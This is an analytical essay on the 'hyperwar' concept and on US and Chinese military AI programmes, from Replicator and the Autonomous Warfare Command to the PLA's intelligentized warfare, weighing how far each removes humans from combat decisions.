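# Hyperwar, the US–China Competition in Military AI, and How Battlefield Experience Changes Policy

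## What hyperwar means and how the claims about it can be tested

Hyperwar is armed conflict in which artificial intelligence (AI) makes almost all the decisions once fighting begins. The retired US Marine Corps general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain gave the word this meaning in "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. They argued that software can read a sensor, choose a target and send an order faster than an officer can read a screen. They therefore expected armed forces to hand over one kind of decision after another, until commanders only set the goals and machines did the rest.

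The United States and China have more money and talent to attempt hyperwar than any other country, and both are putting AI into weapons, intelligence work and command. These facts leave open three questions that have to be answered separately: whether either government wants a war with hardly any human decisions in it, whether each arms because the other does, and whether new systems come from plans written in a capital or from what soldiers find useful in combat.

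### The definition and the people behind it

In the Second World War, "hyperwar" meant a war in several theatres at once, according to MeriTalk's *Does U.S. Have the AI Smarts for the Coming Hyperwar?* (2018). Allen and Husain applied the word to a war's speed instead of its spread. Their article, as quoted by the American Security Project, defines hyperwar as a conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that each turn of the loop takes almost no time.

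John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, used the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) to describe how a combatant responds to events. A pilot notices something, works out what it means, picks a response and carries it out, then looks again at a situation that has changed. Whoever completes the cycle sooner acts on current information while the opponent is still responding to an earlier situation. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, treat observing and orienting as central parts of the loop. Most doubts about machines concern orienting, or making sense of what one sees. Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, adds that each phase contains smaller loops. He describes war as an enormous number of acts of perception, decision and movement happening at once, and computers are good at doing many things at once.

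A ship under missile attack shows how faster machines could leave humans with almost no decisions to make. In June 2025, attack drones came within a mile of a US destroyer defending Israel, according to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026), and one of the destroyers on that mission, the USS Thomas Hudner, fired at least 23 interceptor missiles. Suppose a missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second comes over the radar horizon 27 kilometres away, giving the crew 90 seconds to respond. Say they need 50 seconds to detect and identify it, 20 for an officer to decide what to do and 10 to fire, or 80 in all. Software that does everything except the deciding ten times faster cuts the total to 26 seconds (5 + 20 + 1). The officer's decision now takes more than three quarters of that time, up from a quarter. Better radar and quicker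 launchers could save at most 6 more seconds, so any large saving would have to come from shortening or removing the officer's decision.

Allen and Husain apply this reasoning to the whole of a war, and *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality*, an extract from their later book *Hyperwar: Conflict and Competition in the AI Century*, describes what they think would follow. The supply of command decisions would become practically unlimited, because officers tire and can attend to only so much, whereas a force can copy software cheaply. Coordination would also improve. An attacker needs the stronger force only at the point of contact, and machines could gather scattered sensors and weapons there, strike, and disperse before the defender brought up help. Supply would become simpler, because robots need energy and ammunition but no food or medical evacuation.

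Humans still have a role in hyperwar as Husain describes it. Interviewed for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), he spoke of shrinking the OODA cycle "to nothingness" but said that commanders could still supply intent and that humans decide whether to start hostilities. Others are less sure that this decision will rest with humans. Erskine and Miller (2026) introduce a collection of articles on the prospect of AI playing a part in a government's decision to go to war. Allen and Husain's wording has become looser since 2017. Their *AI Will Change War* (2021) described conflict so automated that it would "eventually" minimize human control over most decisions. That version is close to untestable, because almost any modern military programme could be said to lead there eventually. The 2017 wording is more useful for testing the claim because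 a real case can fail to meet it.

Both authors had standing in defence circles and ties to SparkCognition, an AI company. Allen had commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan and was president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, from 2017 to 2022, according to RUSI's *General (Retd.) John Allen*. Husain founded SparkCognition and ran it through 2023, according to UT Austin's *Amir Husain*. Allen joined its board in June 2016, a year before the article (SparkCognition, 2016). In 2019, when the company was expanding its defence business, Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, joined its advisory board. Husain said in the announcement that Work would "further refine our concept of Hyperwar" (SparkCognition, 2019). In his 2021 article, Husain urged the Pentagon to buy autonomous technology from younger companies and to fund them faster, and he cited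 SparkCognition's own trials as part of the proof that AI "eventually wins". These ties don't make the idea wrong, but they do mean that the evidence for it should come from someone other than Allen and Husain.

### Automation, drones and decision support

Much that newspapers might describe as AI warfare falls well short of the 2017 definition, and the same ship shows why.

Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that a crew can switch on to track and shoot at anything approaching fast. Such a gun is an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The captain still decides where the ship goes, whom it fights and when the gun is on. The gun automates only one narrow task, and navies used such guns for decades before anyone spoke of hyperwar in the new sense.

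The attacker may send drones that pilots on shore steer by radio, in which case a person still picks the target. Husain and Allen themselves distinguish this from hyperwar. They write that such aircraft "simply separate the human pilot from the craft", and the radio link brings delay and the risk of jamming. A war can use up hundreds of thousands of drones while people still make each decision.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides. On the ship, such a program may rank the incoming missiles by danger and recommend an interceptor for each, leaving an officer to press the button. For this to be hyperwar, software would have to detect the raid, assign interceptors across the whole fleet, send aircraft against the launchers on shore and make a new plan when half the launchers survived, acting only on an instruction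 the admiral gave that morning.

Decision support is hard to keep separate from hyperwar, because an officer with four seconds to approve a recommendation may approve everything. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on automation bias, which is over-reliance on an algorithm's recommendations, and algorithm aversion, which is distrusting an algorithm too soon. If automation bias were strong, people would formally approve decisions that machines had in effect made. The hardware offers little protection either. The Center for Public Integrity reported some years ago that designers were still building new weapons to require a person's approval for lethal force, but that minor modifications would be enough to remove that step. To judge how much control a human approver has, one therefore needs to know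 how long that person has to decide, what they can see and how often they refuse.

### The argument for hyperwar and its critics

The case for hyperwar can be put as two claims and a conclusion:

1. AI shortens the time a force needs to decide and act.
2. The side that decides faster wins.
3. So each side must take people out of most decisions, or lose to a rival that does.

The claim that AI shortens decisions is the best supported of these. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress, warned that AI would cut decision time "from minutes to seconds" (quoted in Suchman 2022, *Imaginaries of omniscience*). Staff work has already changed. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, cites a finding that the fire support element of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people to do work that had taken significantly more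 during the Iraq War. That finding measures staffing rather than decision time, and Pfaff attributes the gain only partly to speed and otherwise to a new division of mental work between staff and software. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli 2025) credits COA-GPT, an experimental planning system, with drafting several courses of action and speeding up the tempo of operations.

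Military Strategy Magazine describes trials with theatre army staff officers in which language models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or retain more than a limited amount of text. These results apply to the models tested, and models change quickly. Physical limits are more lasting. AI can speed up decisions, but convoys still have to cross oceans and factories still have to make shells, so a campaign's OODA loop still takes weeks even though the loop for a ship's defences can shrink to a second or two.

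The claim that the faster side wins has less evidence behind it. Husain holds that an enemy with a much slower loop would find it impossible "to contend or respond", and he points to Boyd, whom the commandant of the Marine Corps called an architect of the 1991 victory over Iraq. The commandant was speaking at Boyd's funeral, and the coalition that beat Iraq also controlled the air and had far better equipment. Husain also cites a series of simulated dogfights held in 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an algorithm easily beat a human F-16 pilot. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, two critics of military AI, note in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that a simpler threat fooled the algorithm, which had grown used to complicated ones.

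Pfaff gives a better account of speed, arguing that advantage comes from adapting faster than the enemy and that deciding faster only sometimes helps with this. He imagines a model that flags a group of armoured vehicles because they are too far apart for defence and too irregularly spaced for attack. The soldiers suspect that the vehicles are either a feint or a screen for something more valuable, such as air defences, so they have the model look for radio signals and supply traffic that would support one explanation or the other. A system built purely for speed would have fired at the vehicles, which is what the enemy would have wanted if they were a feint. Deciding seconds faster determines whether a ship survives a missile attack, but it makes little difference in a blockade.

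Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay criticize the conclusion that people must be removed from decisions. Their paper *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) borrows its reasoning from economics. In their framework, as Georgia Tech describes it, any decision has four parts: data about a situation, a prediction drawn from the data, a judgment about what is worth doing, and an action. When one ingredient of a product gets cheaper, people use more of it, and the ingredients that go with it become more valuable. Similarly, machine learning makes prediction easier, so good data and clear judgment become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay had already distinguished prediction from judgment in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which Brookings published while Allen was its president.

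In the ship example, let *p* be the probability that the object on the radar is a missile, *L* the harm if a missile hits, and *A* the harm if the ship shoots down an airliner by mistake. If the interceptor is sure to work, firing is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *L*). A captain who thinks the two harms are equal should fire when *p* is above 50 per cent. One who thinks shooting down an airliner is four times as bad as being hit should fire only when *p* is above 80 per cent. Software can supply *p*, but *A* and *L* cannot be read from a radar screen because they depend on whether the country is at war, who else is in the area and what the government is trying to achieve. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the most advanced air-defence computers of its time, mistook an Iranian airliner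 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

A supporter of hyperwar could reply that the captain can fix *A* and *L* in the morning and let the software apply them all day, which is roughly what Husain means by supplying intent. Whether that works depends on how long those values stay right. Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that AI will have enough of the stable judgment and good data it needs in war, and they expect the enemy to interfere with both. Instead of "rapid robotic wars", they predict uncertainty, friction inside military organisations and chronic controversy. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, likewise concludes that dependence on AI will make human involvement in strategic decisions more important. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Allen and Husain focus on the number of decisions people make and Goldfarb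 and Lindsay focus on their importance. People could make far fewer decisions in a war while each one mattered far more.

Hunter and Bowen go further and deny that AI can command at all, whether in a single engagement or a whole war. They argue that command needs abduction, which means inferring the explanation that would best account for a surprising fact, as when a general wonders why the enemy has left a bridge standing. Machine learning does induction, which means inferring a pattern from many past cases, as when a program learns from thousands of images what a tank looks like. They conclude that more data and computing power will never make machine learning capable of command. They add in a note that general AI exists only in science fiction and that no known line of research could lead to it.

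Hunter and Bowen's objection is the boldest and has aged worst. It concerns machine learning as it stood in 2023, and three years later Pfaff considers AI-enabled systems especially useful for abduction, since they can propose explanations for an odd observation and revise them as reports come in. His example of the armoured vehicles is invented, and the soldiers in it form the first hypotheses, so it shows AI as an assistant, not a commander. Still, it is hard to maintain that the barrier to machine command is one of logic. Hunter and Bowen's worry survives as a problem of trust, which Pfaff explains well. Nobody can check in advance whether a machine's plan will work, and the outcome does not show whether the plan was sound, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation.

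Even if every critic were right about what AI can do, states might still remove people from their decisions if each feared that the other was about to. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* describes the current form of this fear: if adversaries let a machine run the whole loop "without a human gate", they will act at machine speed while the United States waits for a person. The article applies this argument only to certain decisions in settings where attack outpaces defence, and it wants people kept in planning, intelligence and logistics, so its claim is much narrower than hyperwar. States can also cope with a faster enemy by having forces that can absorb a first strike, because they are dispersed, well protected or under the sea, and so do not have to respond within seconds. Suchman objects to the fear itself. She writes that the US commission treated an arms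 race with China as unavoidable, and so never had to consider not building some of these systems.

### Arms race, security dilemma, inadvertent escalation

An arms race is rapid, abnormal growth in the military power of rivals that are reacting to each other. Two countries that both buy large numbers of drones are not in an arms race if each would have bought as many even if the other had bought none. Scholars have formal criteria for telling the difference, which can be checked against the record of spending and deployment.

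In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm even though neither wants war. AI makes this worse because satellite images can show how many launchers a rival has but not whether a person still has to approve each launch, and a cautious government will assume that no one does.

Inadvertent escalation happens when someone takes an action that makes a wider war more likely, without expecting it to. For example, the ship's software might follow its orders and destroy a coastal radar that the enemy also relies on for warning of nuclear attack. The enemy could then see the strike as the start of a much worse attack, even though the captain only wanted to save the ship.

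### Three questions for each case

In an article republished as the Lifeboat Foundation's *Hyperwar Ascendant*, Husain has since written that hyperwar seems to be the paradigm "accepted by militaries the world over". One can check this claim against two national programmes, two wars, a rewritten rule, a spending record, a near miss, a body of simulations and a set of negotiations, provided one asks the same questions of each.

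*Is this hyperwar as national strategy?* Answering yes requires a doctrine, an order, a budget line or a system in service that shows a government intends to take people out of most decisions in war. Large purchases of drones or targeting software are not enough, for the reasons given in the ship example, and neither is a general's speech about machine speed. The Chinese military calls the stage of warfare it expects AI to bring "intelligentized warfare", and its plans have to meet the same standard as American ones.

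Officials' statements are weak evidence that the United States and China are reacting to each other's military AI, because officials in both countries have an incentive to cite the rival when they ask for money. The timing of each side's programs is better evidence, and so is a match between what one side builds and what the other has just fielded. Growth on both sides at once proves little, because cheap commercial AI became available to both countries at the same time, and each would have had reason to adopt it even without a rival.

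*Did combat experience or policy come first?* Battlefield learning means changes in weapons, tactics, organisation or rules that follow from experience in combat, one's own or someone else's. If it drives military AI, the changes should come after the fighting and resemble what worked there. If policy drives military AI, the programme, money and rules should exist before the fighting starts. The order of events can mislead, because an army can learn from using a new weapon in battle only if someone has already decided to pay for it. Each case therefore needs dates for the decision, the funding and the first use in combat, and these will not always support the same explanation.

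## The US programme, from Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

Since 2023 the United States has tried three times to equip its forces with large numbers of autonomous drones. The first attempt, Replicator, was a two-year effort led by the deputy secretary of defense. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over its work in 2025 and later asked for a far larger budget. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced a military command for autonomous weapons. Most of the money for the group and the command depends on a bill that Congress had not passed as of early December 2026.

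### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator in a speech in August 2023. She wanted the armed forces to field thousands of attritable drones, uncrewed systems cheap enough that their users expect to lose many of them, within 18 to 24 months. The aim was to offset China's advantage in mass, meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. Cheap drones looked like the quickest way to do this because a factory can make small drones by the hundred, while a shipyard needs years to build a destroyer.

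Hicks's staff chose drones that the services were already developing or buying, and found about $500 million in fiscal 2024 to speed up production. One of these drones was the Switchblade 600, a small flying bomb that a soldier launches from a tube and directs at a target on a screen. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, also hired companies to write software that would let hundreds of drones work together. That software was the part of Replicator closest to hyperwar, since a Switchblade's operator still chooses the target.

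By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had received hundreds of drones instead of thousands. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that some models were unreliable and that others were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity. Officials had also struggled to find software that could control drones from many makers.

In September 2024 Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, told Replicator's staff to also work on protecting bases from small drones. Eight months earlier a drone had killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The original plan came from thinking about a future war with China, but the addition looks like battlefield learning, because it followed an attack and dealt with the same general threat.

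The Trump administration set up DAWG in 2025, and it "essentially absorbed" Replicator, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Officials have since said little about what the group does, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*.

### The AI strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, issued an AI strategy for the whole department in January 2026. He based it on the premise that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He also described military AI as a race that the faster side wins.

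He mostly meant speed in buying and fielding software. He wanted military users to have new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he gave a board the power to waive internal rules that delayed projects. Allen and Husain, by contrast, were writing about the speed of decisions in combat. The Pentagon could approve a new targeting program in one month instead of two years without helping the officer who uses it choose a target any faster.

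One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, comes closer to their idea. Its developers are to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for work ranging from planning a campaign to striking a target. Hegseth described this as battle management and decision support, so a person would still formally decide, though that step could later be removed.

Whether Hegseth's premise is right depends on whether the mistake can be undone. If a program sends spare parts to the wrong depot, a clerk can correct it the next day, and the department has gained months of use by not waiting for a better version. But nobody can undo the shooting down of an airliner that a program mistook for a missile. Replicator's managers also put speed first, and some of the drones they chose did not work reliably, which is a warning even for less dangerous systems. Hegseth's supporters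 could answer that Replicator was slowed by old purchasing rules that he is now removing. That is a fair point about the late deliveries, but it does not explain the faulty drones.

### A budget 242 times larger

In spring 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for DAWG in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The group had received $225.9 million for 2026. The request was part of a plan to spend more than $70 billion on drones and defences against them, which officials called the largest such investment in US history.

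Only $1 billion of DAWG's money was in the Pentagon's regular budget. The other $53.6 billion was in a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that reconciliation money suited DAWG because the department has longer to spend it and the technology changes quickly. The White House budget office also wanted to use reconciliation to fund Republican priorities without agreeing to matching increases elsewhere, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

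Officials have described only in general terms what the $54.6 billion would buy. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, said it would pay for developing new capabilities in weeks. Hurst said the drone money would go into "existing systems and technologies", and that the services would run many of the programmes themselves. He called DAWG a "pathfinder" that tests companies' products and gives them live feedback. CSIS warns that public budget documents contain little about such centrally managed funds, which gives the defense secretary's office flexibility but makes it harder for Congress to check how it spends them.

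Congress has been unwilling to provide the reconciliation money, and much of the resistance has come from Republicans. In July, by two votes, the House adopted a budget resolution, the first step towards a reconciliation bill. It allowed $60 billion for defence, and the Senate did not vote on a resolution before the November elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). President Trump pressed senators on 12 November to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats took control of Congress in January. Six days later John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" and that any smaller one would have to fill the gap left by operations in Venezuela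 and Iran (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

A $60 billion reconciliation bill would leave little for drones, because the administration wants $47 billion for munitions and $17.1 billion for Golden Dome, a missile defence system, which together exceed the whole bill. If Congress instead cut every request in the package by the same proportion, DAWG would get about $9.2 billion from it. The table shows DAWG's total for 2027 in each case, assuming Congress also approves the $1 billion in the regular budget.

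| Outcome in Congress | DAWG's money for 2027 | Compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No reconciliation money | $1 billion | 4 times |
| $60 billion for defence, shared in proportion | about $10.2 billion | 45 times |
| Full request | $54.6 billion | 242 times |

Even the smallest of these sums would be fast growth for a Pentagon programme, though it is less than 2 per cent of the administration's request. The House Appropriations Committee put $1 billion for DAWG in its version of the regular spending bill, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*. Senate appropriators published a $1.1 trillion bill in November that moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation requests into the regular budget, with drones among the priorities. Because the bill's total almost exactly matches the president's request for regular spending, other military programmes would have to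 shrink to make room.

The senators also objected to funding defence through reconciliation. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argued that companies invest in new factories when they expect steady orders, which a single large payment does not provide. They added that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The argument about steady orders is especially strong for attritable drones, because a military that expects to lose them has to keep buying them.

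The annual defence policy act, which sets rules and authorises programmes but supplies no money, was also unfinished. Both chambers released versions on 8 December with a total of $1.141 trillion, but differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*. The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed boats and on making small drones of different makes work together. On 7 December, Political Wire's *Thune Tests Johnson with Senate Megabill* (2026) quoted a report that senators were assembling much of the year's unfinished legislation into one large bill while House leaders balked. Hurst had already told Breaking Defense for *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026) that some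 efforts might have to wait until fiscal 2028.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The idea of a separate command appeared in Congress before Hegseth adopted it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence policy bill that would allow, but not require, the Pentagon to create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. The command would have special powers to test equipment and limited powers to buy it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). Congressional officials said Ukraine's example had partly inspired the proposal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

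Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 in a speech to troops at Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia. He said it would have "service-like authorities". In the US military, services such as the Army and Navy recruit, train and equip people, while combatant commands direct them in operations. A command with service-like authorities does some of both. Special Operations Command has worked this way since the 1980s, buying equipment that its own troops need. The same arrangement for drones could let a single four-star officer choose a model, train people to use it and change the purchase order if it fails in combat.

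Hegseth called this "warfighting acquisition" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Soldiers would work directly with engineers and entrepreneurs, and units near the front would have more say over what the military buys. He also announced new career paths for specialists in autonomous systems. In October, he said each service would set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

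A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare all this. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who had led the development of uncrewed boats and aircraft for special operations. Hegseth named the project after the battle of 1415 in which English archers beat a larger French army in heavy armour, and he compared cheap drones to the longbow. Longbows were much cheaper than armoured knights, so the comparison concerns cost rather than the speed of decisions.

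*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo that West and Strasiser sent to senior officials on 30 November. The memo gave the team until 4 December to issue guidance to the forces and direct the services on robotics careers, and until the end of December to consult Congress about the command's powers. The Pentagon was to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial operational capability, when it can begin limited work, by 1 October 2027.

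Creating a new combatant command requires legislation. As a fallback, West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That would let him give the command powers he already holds, but not money that Congress has not approved. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds were to come from the reconciliation bill, whose passage is doubtful. If Congress approves neither the legislation nor the money, the command may open on time with a headquarters and a commander but very little under its control.

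### From China to Ukraine and Iran

The reasons officials give for the programme have shifted since 2023. Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to China. When Hegseth introduced the command, he said a lesson from Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". This is close to Pfaff's view that armies gain more from adapting faster than from deciding faster. Whitney explained the budget request by pointing to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and on a large scale.

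Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who directs DAWG, cited Ukraine and Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026. Breaking Defense's *'Truly concerns me'* reports his remark that an enemy can attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone. An attacker who lost a thousand such drones to sink the ship would have spent $100 million, a twentieth of the ship's price. Marks concluded that the United States was "on the losing end of that cost imposition curve".

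He said this while warning that his programme would lose momentum without money from Congress. That gave him a strong reason to mention Ukraine and Iran, the wars legislators were reading about in 2026. The order of events is better evidence. The Pentagon created DAWG in 2025, so Epic Fury cannot explain why the group exists, though it may have strengthened the case for a bigger budget. The war in Ukraine could have influenced every stage, because Russia's full-scale invasion came 18 months before Hicks's speech. The war's clearest effect is on the design of the command, since the congressional officials named Ukraine's example as an influence months before Hegseth's announcement.

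China remains part of the argument, and the Senate appropriators list it first among adversaries, ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea. They also complain of the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in US training and doctrine. If they are right, foreign wars have changed what American officials say and ask for faster than how American soldiers train. Senior leaders decided in 2023 to buy cheap drones in bulk, and combat has since provided new arguments for that decision and shaped some of the programme's organisation. This does not establish whether the United States is in an arms race with China.

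### What the documents commit the United States to

Neither Hegseth's AI strategy nor the mission statement in the November memo contains the word "hyperwar". West and Strasiser wrote that the command would lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", adapt them and win "the cost exchange". A force could do all of that even if every drone had a human pilot. When Hurst presented the budget, he said the future of combat was "manned-unmanned teaming", in which crewed and uncrewed systems fight together.

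The published plans commit the Pentagon to choosing a commander, creating career paths and opening a headquarters by a set date. They include no target for the share of combat decisions that machines should make, or any point at which officers should stop making them. A separate document, Directive 3000.09, governs what a weapon may do by itself. On this public record, the US programme does not make hyperwar a national strategy.

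Buying drones in such numbers could still push the military towards it. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each needs a decision once a minute, the operator has three seconds for each decision. With 200 drones, the operator would have three tenths of a second, which is too short to do anything but let the software choose. A military that wants hundreds of thousands of drones must therefore train an enormous number of operators or hand over many of their decisions to software, whether or not anyone has written a strategy for doing so. The "orchestration tools for autonomy" that Hurst says DAWG is testing thus matter more to the question than the number of drones it buys.

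Marks says that all of DAWG's systems are classified, so nobody outside the programme can see how much those tools decide. The difficulties he does discuss are more ordinary. On a visit to a special forces group in Alabama, he heard that its soldiers were exercising with six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills. He wants the military to choose one or two and train everyone on those.

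## China's plans for intelligentized warfare

Xi Jinping told China's armed forces to speed up their adoption of AI in October 2017, almost six years before the Pentagon announced Replicator. Chinese leaders have set dates for preparing for intelligentized warfare, the stage of warfare they expect AI to bring. Some Chinese officers have described a future close to hyperwar, in which combat moves too fast for people to follow. The military's purchases so far have been more modest. The Communist Party is also determined to control its army, which gives it reasons both to want AI in command and to fear it.

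### From machines to networks to AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy, air force and missile force, divides its modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization means acquiring modern ships, aircraft and vehicles, and informatization means linking them through sensors and data networks. Intelligentization means using AI to interpret the data and to support or automate decisions. A mechanized missile battery has a launcher on a truck, and an informatized one also receives a ship's position from a satellite. In an intelligentized force, software would compare satellite images, radar tracks and radio signals, identify each ship, and recommend a battery to fire at it. The analyst Elsa Kania (2017) explained in *Battlefield Singularity* that AI came after networks because the networks had created more data than the PLA could process well.

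At the 2017 Party Congress, Xi asked the PLA to complete basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and to accelerate intelligentization, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Two years later, China's government wrote in a defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", but admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanizing.

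In October 2020 the Party announced that by 2027 it would speed up the "integrated development" of all three phases, so the PLA would no longer wait to finish one before starting the next. The Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, had adopted this goal privately in late 2019, according to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The Commission keeps its strategy secret, but the Pentagon thinks the Commission began revising it in late 2022, probably with minor changes and a renewed focus on intelligentization and great-power competition.

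Since 2021, PLA writers have described how they would use AI against the United States under a concept called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. Sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space would feed one network. AI would search the data for weak points in the way US forces work together, and commanders would strike those points with whichever weapons were best placed. Against an aircraft carrier, for instance, the weak point might be the tanker aircraft that refuel its fighters. The tankers keep moving, so commanders might have only minutes to hit one, and software that found the opportunity quickly would be very useful.

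### The battlefield singularity

Kania found that some Chinese military thinkers went further and expected warfare to reach a "singularity", a point beyond which the human mind could not keep pace with combat. They reasoned, much as Allen and Husain did, that a commander who had to approve every action would hold back his own force. He would therefore move from "in the loop", where he approves each action, to "on the loop", where he supervises and can step in. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people planned, administered and commanded.

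In Kania's account, a Go match did more than any war to inspire this thinking. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and the result prompted high-level military seminars in China. One Chinese commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The match was good evidence that a machine could plan many moves ahead and find strong ones that experts had missed. But it was poor evidence about war, because Go players see every stone and the rules never change, which let AlphaGo prepare by playing against itself millions of times. A commander sees only part of the battlefield, and the enemy tries to make that part misleading.

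The PLA never agreed on the singularity as doctrine. Kania found no consensus about AI within it, and Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology work, expected the highest form of intelligence to combine humans and machines. The idea also had American roots, since Chinese authors used Boyd's OODA loop and closely studied Pentagon projects. Americans have since taken up the Chinese idea. In CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's study, warns that militaries everywhere are heading for a "battlefield singularity".

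In 2021, Kevin Pollpeter and other researchers at CNA, an American research organisation, described a less extreme vision based on Chinese writings. According to Asia Times' summary, people would keep strategic control but have only limited control over autonomous weapons in battle. The table compares Chinese thinking with hyperwar as Allen and Husain defined it in 2017.

| Feature | Hyperwar | Intelligentized warfare |
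|---|---|---|
| Who promotes it | A retired general and a technology entrepreneur | China's political and military leaders |
| What AI is for | Deciding and acting in combat | Combat, intelligence, training and psychological warfare |
| What people do | Set goals, with almost no part in the OODA loop | Keep strategic control, with less control over weapons in battle |
| How AI brings victory | Through a faster loop | Through a faster loop and better knowledge of the enemy's weak points |
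| Combat too fast for people | Part of the definition | A prediction by some officers, absent from the published goals |

Intelligentization is clearly national strategy in China, because the Party has included it in official plans and set a date for it. The public record does not show that China has adopted hyperwar as national strategy. The PLA could fully meet its published goal for 2027 with AI advising officers who still made every important decision.

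### What the PLA has displayed and ordered

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* includes a photograph of the PLA's four-legged "robotic wolves". A parade cannot show whether such machines can find a target without help. In July 2024, the analyst Jacob Stokes said in CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI".

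An exercise in March 2026 came closer to a test. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes a swarm of L30 uncrewed boats that patrolled and made interceptions off the southern city of Zhuhai. Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, so if one drops out, the others can cover its area without waiting for an order. According to Ruzic, the L30s spread their decisions across the group in this way. An exercise off China's own coast could not show how they would manage against an enemy who was jamming their links and shooting at them.

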